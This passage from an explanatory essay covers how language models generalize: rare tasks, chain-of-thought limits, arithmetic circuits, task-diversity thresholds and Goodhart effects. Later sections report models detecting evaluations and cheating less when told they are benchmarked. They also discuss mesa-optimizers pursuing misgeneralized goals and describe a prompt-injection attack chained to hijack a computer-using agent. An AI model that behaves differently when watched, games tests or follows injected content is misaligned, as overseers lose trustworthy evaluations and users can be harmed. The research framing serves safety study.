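These scores are out of date. They come from 2023 models that mostly had to answer without working through the problem, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks were harder for such models, not impossible. Models at the time also struggled to count letters. GPT-4 could count 30 letters correctly and then answer 30 for a list of 29, because 30 is a more common number. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a small letter-counting test in which six newer models were right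 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way.

### What reasoning changed

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave an early version some of the same tests. On the paired tasks, it scored about the same on the common and rare versions. It joined second letters correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

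Scores that high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but did better with 13 when the sentence was improbable. Output probability also still had a large effect, with o1's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranging from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable.

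The length of o1's reasoning followed a similar pattern. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported how many tokens (words and pieces of words) it contained. On all four tasks with varying output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and for rare ciphers than for common ones, although accuracy was nearly equal within each pair. The other three pairs showed almost no difference in length. In the formula V(h; P), part of the disadvantage of a rare task had moved from the quality of the result, u, to the running cost, c, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would miss it.

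These tests don't show how large the effect is in the strongest models of 2026. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other models still far from perfect at tracing the consequences of imagined changes to the world. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, perhaps because those scenarios were more familiar or because scientific laws make consequences easier to work out. The test doesn't separate these two explanations.

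### Chains of thought outside the training distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought often just imitates the chains in the training data, although it looks like a general procedure because the model seems to work out each case afresh. To know exactly what the training data contained, they trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One was rot-13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moved the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate steps and the answer.

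The models got everything right on combinations they had seen in training. Zhao and colleagues then trained on three of the four combinations, leaving out the one that moves the first letter twice. The models had seen moving the first letter as both the first and the second step, but they solved only 0.01% of the new problems, even though they named the right steps.

In another test, the models learned the two operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They always gave the correct answer but wrote the wrong steps. Both orders give the same result, so a model could use the order it had learned and still answer correctly.

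Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a model's expected loss in use. Leaving out a small term for the size of the sample, it is

loss in use ≤ loss in training + 2BΔ

Here B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no cases in common. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit only guarantees that the loss is at most B, which is already true by definition. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem allows complete failure but doesn't predict it, and any evidence of failure has to come from the experiments.

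In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that solving the task isn't reasoning, because there is only one path to the answer. Real reasoning models often backtrack when an approach fails. He adds that the models were tiny, with about 600,000 parameters, and that people also reason badly outside their own fields. Zhao and colleagues have since reported similar results for larger models, including two with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they trained further on the letter problems. Size is therefore no longer a strong objection.

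The point about going back still holds, and training on three combinations of two operations is very narrow. Models that train on enough different tasks can learn a general procedure instead. Even in this experiment, the models quickly learned the new combination from further training in which only about 0.015% of the data showed it. Still, the experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself make a method general.

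The type of training also matters. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three operations, then tested them on new chains of two to eight. Models that had only imitated worked solutions got worse quickly as the chains got longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised accuracy on unseen combinations by an average of about 40 percentage points. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models that practiced on chains reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with only 14.8% for models that practiced on single operations.

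*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The training problems left out every solution of the form A/B + C and all longer solutions built from it. The model still learned to produce these solutions, starting with the shorter ones. It could write such formulas before this training but rarely used them on the right puzzles.

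Results for mathematics were less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised models' accuracy above 69% on many individual skills, but that they almost always failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Together with the other two experiments, these results suggest that models are more likely to combine skills if their training rewards it.

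### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model uses one general method or many special ones, so some researchers examine its internal activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. They replaced the activity of one part of a model with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. They found a small set of important neurons, units that become active for certain inputs and make certain outputs more likely. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get most answers right.

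Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or the size of one of the two numbers. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours even answers, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three, and a fourth rule favouring answers between 140 and 165 leaves only 158. Each neuron has only a small effect on the answer, so the mechanism is closer to a weighted sum of cues than to take-the-best.

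Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers from 95% by an average of 29 points, and had less effect on other problems. The rules sometimes fail because a neuron stays inactive when it should respond, or pushes too weakly towards the right answer. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so the errors don't seem to come from a shortage of rules.

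Other studies describe the same calculations differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by rotation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate mechanisms for the units, tens and hundreds. In an analysis published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One produced an estimate near 92 and the other a last digit of 5, which together give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

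A narrow rule can still have many uses. Haiku's rule for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped to predict the year of volume 36. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that three Llama models each use a shared core of neurons for sums written as symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a sum in one format but not in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity probably carries much of the answer, so this doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem unaided. It does suggest that the model failed because of how its rules responded to the format, rather than because it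 lacked suitable rules.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of reuse. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons help it add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that different groups of these neurons find the remainder of the sum for different divisors. For example, 6 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10.

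Each group does a narrow job, but together they add any two numbers within a certain range. "Many rules" and "one procedure" can therefore describe the same mechanism. Its reliability depends on the range over which it works. When Llama got month questions wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues still found the correct sum inside the model in 63% of their tests. It had added 20 and 10 correctly but failed to turn 30 into June. These studies concern single steps in fairly small models, but a reasoning model can write out a long calculation or hand it to a program.

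### What the 2026 proofs refute

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof and a version in the proof-checking language Lean. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had already shown that the Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

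No training text contained these results, so they refute the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. They also refute the claim that a model can't combine known ideas into an important new argument.

There was already some evidence from weaker models that language models don't depend on surface patterns alone. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described invented languages to GPT-4o and three other models without giving any examples, so that following the rules meant writing very unusual text. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, though the models' writing still tended towards ordinary language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) likewise argues that today's models don't rely purely on shallow heuristics, although earlier ones often did.

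The claim that each step of a language model's new proof follows a familiar pattern is hard to refute, but the same is true of most human proofs. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that almost anything counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be as abstract as we like.

The proofs don't contradict McCoy and colleagues' claim that a model is less reliable when the task or the correct answer is rare. A proof shows that a model can succeed, but not how often. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and a proof checker could discard the failures. A person who asked an unusual question once, with no way to check the answer, would have only a 1% chance of getting a correct one. The errors are also hard to notice, because a model biased toward probable text tends to make plausible mistakes. A proof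 checker would reject a wrong step however natural it looked, but few readers would suspect, for example, that "collaborate with others" should have been "collaborate with otters".

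## When varied training yields a general procedure

Zhao and colleagues trained models on three combinations of two letter operations, and the models failed on the fourth. Three separate rules were enough to solve every training problem. If there had been thousands of combinations, storing a rule for each would have taken much more capacity than learning the operations once and applying them in turn. More varied training should therefore be more likely to produce a general procedure.

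### A budget for rules and search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) turn this idea into a toy model. They measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits pick out one in 1,024. Training uses this power to select a network. The trained network can also use optimization power of its own, by searching for an action that suits its situation. Such a search helps in chess, but a few fixed rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

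Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, or way of acting. Training has P bits to spend (P is an amount here, not a probability distribution). A network that applies x bits of search in every situation costs f(x) bits of training. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into ready-made rules, divided among the N kinds. Search doesn't have to be divided, because the network runs it afresh on whatever situation comes up. Each situation therefore gets a total of

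(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the x with the highest total. If f is smooth and its slope rises with x, the total is highest where f′(x) = N. At that point, one more bit of search takes N bits of training. Used on rules instead, those N bits would also add one bit for each kind of situation.

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², then f′(x) = 2x, so the best x is N/2 and the total is 1,000/N + N/4. Rules alone would give 1,000/N, so search adds N/4.

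| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits of search (x) | Bits from rules | Total | Total with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing to the total when there are two kinds of situation, but raises it by 40% when there are forty. With a hundred kinds, x = N/2 would require 2,500 bits, more than the budget allows, so training uses the whole budget on search and x reaches only 31.6.

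Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). It looks through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the model, its mesa-objective. Training selects models by a base objective, such as average reward, which can differ from the mesa-objective. A bottle cap is a product of optimization but not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it.

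### What the toy model leaves out

Hubinger and colleagues say their model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions", including that no two kinds of situation can share a policy. If forty kinds fell into four groups with one good policy each, N would in effect be 4, and search would add one bit to 250. It is also unclear how to count kinds in a real environment, where the broad features may be constant and the details random, or the reverse.

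Hubinger and colleagues also assume that f(x) doesn't depend on N, because a search algorithm is much the same everywhere, though they concede that this is only roughly true. Training can't use more than P bits, and the computing power available when the model runs limits x. With a limit of 5 bits, the total for forty kinds would be 29.4 instead of 35. The limit is probably much higher for today's reasoning models than for the networks of 2019, because today's models can write out long chains of thought. Hubinger and colleagues expected that the ability to store intermediate results would make learned search more likely.

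Training might also fail to find a search algorithm worth having, because it improves a network by small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless. A rough way to include this is to assume that any search at all requires a fixed 100 extra bits, say. With ten kinds of situation, the best total with search is then 92.5, less than the 100 from rules alone. Search does better only if there are more than twenty kinds.

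Varied training is not strictly necessary. A network trained on a single long maze could learn to solve mazes in general if training strongly favoured short descriptions, because a maze-solving algorithm can be shorter than a list of every turn.

### Two ways to solve the same tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how the variety of training tasks affects transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x, also a list of eight numbers, with an output y. The output was w·x, the sum of the products of matching numbers, plus some noise. The transformer had to predict the output for the next input. This is called in-context learning because the network's parameters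 stay fixed and it has to infer the task from the prompt.

The transformer was trained only on M tasks drawn from a bell-curve distribution, with fresh examples of each, and then tested on new tasks from the same distribution. The best possible predictor is known for both the training tasks and the new ones.

The memorizing predictor is best for the training tasks. It assumes that the hidden task is one of the M it has seen, and gives training task wᵢ a weight proportional to

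exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then averages the training tasks' predictions using these weights, so a task that fits the examples badly has almost no influence.

The generalizing predictor is best for new tasks. It assumes that the hidden task could be any draw from the bell curve, which leads to ridge regression with the penalty θ on large weights set to σ². Ridge regression is also the starting point of Parpart and colleagues' analysis of heuristics.

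For example, let each task be a single number w, let the training tasks be 1 and −1, and let σ² be 0.25. In a prompt, input 1 gives 0.5 and input 2 gives 1, which fits a new task, w = 0.5. The memorizing predictor gives w = 1 about 500 million times the weight of w = −1, so it predicts 4 for an input of 4. Ridge regression estimates w as 0.48 and predicts 1.9, close to the correct answer of 2. If the hidden task is w = 1 and the examples have no noise, the memorizing predictor correctly predicts 4, and ridge regression predicts 3.8.

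The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, so a transformer that minimized its training loss perfectly would fail on many new tasks.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer did about as well as the memorizing predictor on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression, and somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks it crossed what Raventós and colleagues call the task-diversity threshold. Below the threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the memorizing predictor, but above it, more examples made it more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

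The transformer generalized after training on fewer tasks than it would take to cover the whole range of possibilities. When Raventós and colleagues increased the length of w from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that length. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derive a similar contrast for a simplified transformer whose errors they can calculate. Given long prompts and plenty of data, this model starts to generalize once there are as many tasks as numbers in w. That is far fewer than the full transformer needed, perhaps because the simplified network can't represent the memorizing predictor, so training never pushes it in that direction.

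Giving a small transformer more capacity, by making it wider or deeper, raised the threshold. Weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the number of tasks matters less than how closely their overall statistics match the bell curve. They trained a simple network on only four tasks, each a list of three numbers, chosen so that the tasks averaged zero and were spread equally in all directions. The network solved new tasks almost perfectly and hadn't begun to memorize after a billion training examples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 ordinary random tasks, and these generalized and later memorized. The transformers kept generalizing throughout training when the 256 tasks also matched the bell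 curve in their fourth-order statistics, which describe how common extreme values are.

So adding tasks at random is an inefficient way to get the right statistics, at least in linear regression, the only problem Turnbull and Simon studied. But few developers know the distribution of future tasks well enough to choose a small set this carefully. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) measures variety by the structure of the tasks instead of their number, and shows that training on tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces can let a model solve tasks that had zero probability in training.

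### Why longer training can bring memorization back

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that transformers can learn to generalize and then lose the ability as training continues, which is called transient generalization. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers on regression, classification and predicting draws from urns, and described each network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The log odds in favour of memorizing are

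η = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here t is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is, since it has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data, adjusted by a fitted exponent. The constants γ and α are also fitted. At η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight, and at η = 3 the memorizing one has about 95% of the weight.

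Early in training the complexity term is larger, so the network generalizes. The advantage in loss builds up as training continues, while the difference in complexity stays the same, so memorizing eventually wins. The switch comes at

t* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

More tasks delay the switch in two ways. The network has more to store, which raises ΔK, and the training tasks resemble the full distribution more closely, which lowers ΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK and halving ΔL would delay the switch by a factor of 16. An experimenter who trains every network for the same time would therefore see a threshold in the number of tasks.

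With only three fitted constants for each type of problem, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. It also captured the tendency of wider networks to memorize more, as if they had a weaker preference for simplicity. But the formula assumes a preference for simplicity without explaining it, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested it only on problems where two predictors explain nearly all of a network's behaviour.

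Turnbull and Simon offer a different explanation, in which generalizing is incomplete memorizing and two strategies don't need to compete inside the network. Their networks first learn the average of the training tasks, then a simple formula close to ridge regression, and only later the details that identify individual tasks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate general and memorizing circuits in small transformers trained on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the prompt and averages what came next. The memorizing circuit identifies which training process produced the sequence and retrieves that process's stored probabilities. When there were fewer than about 94 training processes, the network memorized them before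 the general circuit could form. This threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit alone. It therefore depends on how fast the two circuits are learned relative to each other, as well as on the data.

### Whether generalization has to end

Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers for four times as long, and those above the threshold didn't return to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks. The two results are consistent if switching to memorizing takes far longer than anyone trained. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the basic contrast, with the loss on new tasks rising during training when there are few training tasks and falling steadily when there are many.

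Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data it takes for a model to switch from a general predictor to a specialised one in a simplified model of text. Each document has one of D topics, and each topic has its own probabilities for K words. The general predictor estimates these probabilities by counting the words in the document so far and adding one to each count. The amount of training data needed to learn this rule doesn't depend on D. The specialised predictor, which uses the probabilities of the D topics, takes over when the number of training words passes roughly D times K. With 512 topics and 32 words, that is about 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles this figure, which delays specialisation but doesn't prevent it. One-layer transformers followed the predicted scales closely.

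Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that memorization must eventually replace generalization as the data grow, unless limits on the network's size or training prevent it. Gibson and colleagues' results suggest that size can be such a limit. Their transformers generalized for a time and then memorized when trained on between about 94 and 7,000 processes. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect generalization to last because the network can't store that many processes. They extrapolated this figure from how quickly the delay before memorization grew, since no finite training run can show that memorization will never happen.

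Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorizing", because the specialised predictor stores topics rather than documents and works well on new documents about old topics. It fits the expected distribution very well, so the loss of generality is easy to miss while test results on familiar tasks keep improving. A developer who wants to stop training in time has to test on tasks missing from training.

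Something similar happens with long inputs. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) tested transformers on inputs longer than those in training. With weight decay, their performance peaked after about 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then fell. Without it, performance reached a higher peak at 44,000 steps. Weight decay had made generalization easier for Raventós and colleagues but lowered the peak here, so it isn't a dependable remedy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helped substantially.

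### Larger language models

Nobody has yet located a task-diversity threshold in a large language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them.

The closest evidence comes from *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested saved versions of open language models from different points in training. One prompt contained three subtraction and addition problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. On problems of this type, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

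The model went back and forth, unlike small transformers, which switched only once. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which ones win. Averaging the parameters of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The 32-billion-parameter model generalized more often than the 7-billion-parameter one, whereas wider networks memorized more in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments. This difference may be because a larger network in those experiments could store more of a short list of tasks, while no language model can store every sum.

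Other researchers have varied the later stages of training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one domain made language-model agents better there but often worse elsewhere. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B improved more on mathematics after training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four coding environments than after training on 25,000 real programming problems. However, the two sets differed in more than variety.

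*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, in which models were trained on either more or less varied worked solutions before the same reinforcement learning. With the more varied solutions, OLMo 3 7B solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts in environments that were included in the reinforcement learning but not in the worked solutions. It also did better on problems harder than any in training. These results make it likely that variety helps large models too, but they don't show whether the models learned a general procedure or a larger number of narrow rules.

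### Reliability and goals

The same variety in training may also favour mesa-optimizers, which is a problem for alignment. Training adjusts a network based on its behaviour, so a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective can persist as long as both lead to good results in training. A narrow rule used outside its range will often just fail, but a search can find an effective way to reach the wrong goal, a problem called goal misgeneralization.

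Hubinger and colleagues also expect complex environments to favour proxies for the base objective, because a good proxy saves computation. People avoid pain directly, for example, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Penalising a network for its running time might discourage search, but it would also favour proxies in any search that did develop. More varied training can help rule out a proxy, though, if it includes situations where the proxy and the base objective require different actions.

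The experiments with small transformers show that varied training can favour general methods over stored answers, but not that it favours mesa-optimizers. Ridge regression and looking up what followed earlier occurrences of a state are both general procedures, but neither involves searching through plans, and the tasks gave the networks nothing to plan for.

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that better generalization can also make safety training more effective. They compared two saved versions of OLMo 3 32B, one of which had generalized better on their simple tests. After further training on mathematics, that version scored 36.3% on difficult science questions, against 29.8% for the other. After training that included safety examples, it scored 53% on resisting attacks in which someone writes the start of a harmful reply for the model to continue, against 21% for the other. But harmful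 lessons can generalize too. Training on insecure code made some saved versions more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others slightly safer.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping each system's tasks narrow, for example by building many specialised services instead of one general system. The toy model gives a rough estimate of how much extra training this would take. If twenty services each handle two of the forty kinds of situation and share the 1,000 bits of training equally, each situation gets 25.5 bits instead of 35, and only one of those bits comes from search. Matching the general system would take 1,380 bits of training in total, or 38% more. The extra training may be worthwhile if no other kinds of situation ever come up. But in a new kind of situation, a narrow service could apply only one bit of search, compared with the general system's 20.

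## How situations change after design, and how far losses can grow

New kinds of situation come up for different reasons, and the reason affects how far the deployment distribution can move from the expected one.

Sometimes a method stays the same while its environment changes, as when people built the asphalt roads on which mayflies now lay their eggs.

In other cases, people put a system to new uses. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. A check that reviews one action at a time can approve every step of a long sequence that ends badly. OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful if they match real tasks in length as well as in kind. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model on them also made it behave more safely in use.

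### Models that recognise a test

A test can differ from real use in ways that its designers overlook but a model can detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. For each model, a simple classifier using this activity, given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

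A model can have such a signal without acting on it, and the evidence on whether it affects behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

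Anthropic's recent model Claude Fable 5.2 seems to cheat less when told it is in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and, in some attempts, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

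A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar cases in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, though probably for a different reason from the one *EvalDetectBench* gives. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

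A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it mistook the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

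OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for ranking models even though its failure rates were wrong. But newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies and artificial obstacles, so they may not mistake a test environment for a real one as earlier models did.

### Shifts that the system itself causes

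A planner might choose sites for windmills using an accurate model of wind speeds. If many windmills go up in one area, they slow the wind there, and the model no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give this example in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant call the windmill case causal Goodhart, and point out that it can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly.

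Strong optimization can cause a shift without changing the world, by selecting unusual cases. In extremal Goodhart, someone picks the option with the most extreme value on some measure, but the measure is a good guide to the goal only in the ordinary range. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose x units of fertiliser bring a benefit of 10x − 0.1x², but a farmer has data only for amounts up to 10 and fits the line 10x. Within that range, the line overestimates the benefit by at most 10. If the farmer can use up to 200 units and picks the amount with the highest predicted benefit, he will use all 200, expecting a benefit of 2,000 and getting a loss of 2,000. The best amount was 50, with a benefit of 250.

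Extremal Goodhart can also happen when a relationship changes outside the range where it was observed. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitudes fails higher up, even if it fitted the low-altitude data well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such failures as especially worrying because the optimizer's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. A learned proxy goal can fail in the same way.

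Even if the relationship between a measure and true quality stays the same everywhere, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. If true quality and measurement error both follow bell curves with the same spread, an option that scores 4 points above average has a true quality only 2 points above average, on average. Choosing a higher score still helps, but less than expected.

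El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether selecting harder on a measure keeps helping depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. For example, suppose a million candidates have true values on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact, except that it overrates a random one in 10,000 candidates by 20 points. The top 10% by this measure have an average true value of about 1.75. The top 0.01% have an average of about 0, no better than the whole million, because the 100 overrated candidates take all the top places. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, as here, and strong when it does harm.

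### Adversaries

An attacker can look for inputs that make a system fail and send only those. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through the content it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites. Ordinary use would almost never produce those inputs, so a test based on it would very likely have missed the problem.

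People can have the same effect without wanting to harm anyone. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, until people started breeding cobras for the reward.

### How much the expected loss can grow

Let P be the expected distribution, Q the deployment distribution, and ℓ(s) the loss in situation s, which is never negative. If no situation becomes more than M times as likely, then Q(s) ≤ M · P(s) for every s, and therefore

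Σₛ Q(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ M · Σₛ P(s) · ℓ(s)

Each term on the left is at most M times the matching term on the right, so the expected loss grows at most M-fold. If M is 50, a method that fails in 1 of 10,000 cases under P fails in at most 50 of 10,000 after the shift. The failure rate rises that far only if the shift makes every failing situation 50 times as common.

Relying on the bound requires measuring the original failure rate more precisely. By the 3/n rule, about 600 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a method fails in at most 0.5% of cases when nothing shifts. If a shift can multiply the failure rate by up to M = 50, showing the same 0.5% limit after the shift takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

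Nothing follows about situations to which P gave zero weight. If one of them occurs in use, no finite M satisfies the condition, and a method with a perfect record could fail there every time. The best we can do is count these situations separately. If they make up a share z of deployment, no loss exceeds B, and every other situation becomes at most M times as likely, then

loss in use ≤ M · expected loss + z · B

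With the numbers above, if 1% of cases in use are entirely new and each failure causes a loss of one unit, the limit is 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. The bound that Zhao and colleagues used for chains of thought instead adds a penalty for the total variation distance, which can make it useless here because a 50-fold shift can bring that distance to 0.98.

M, the largest factor by which a shift multiplies the probability of any input, depends on what causes the shift. When the shift comes from picking the best of N random candidates, M is at most N, because each candidate has only N chances to be drawn. M is a billion if an attacker always sends an input that originally had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing.

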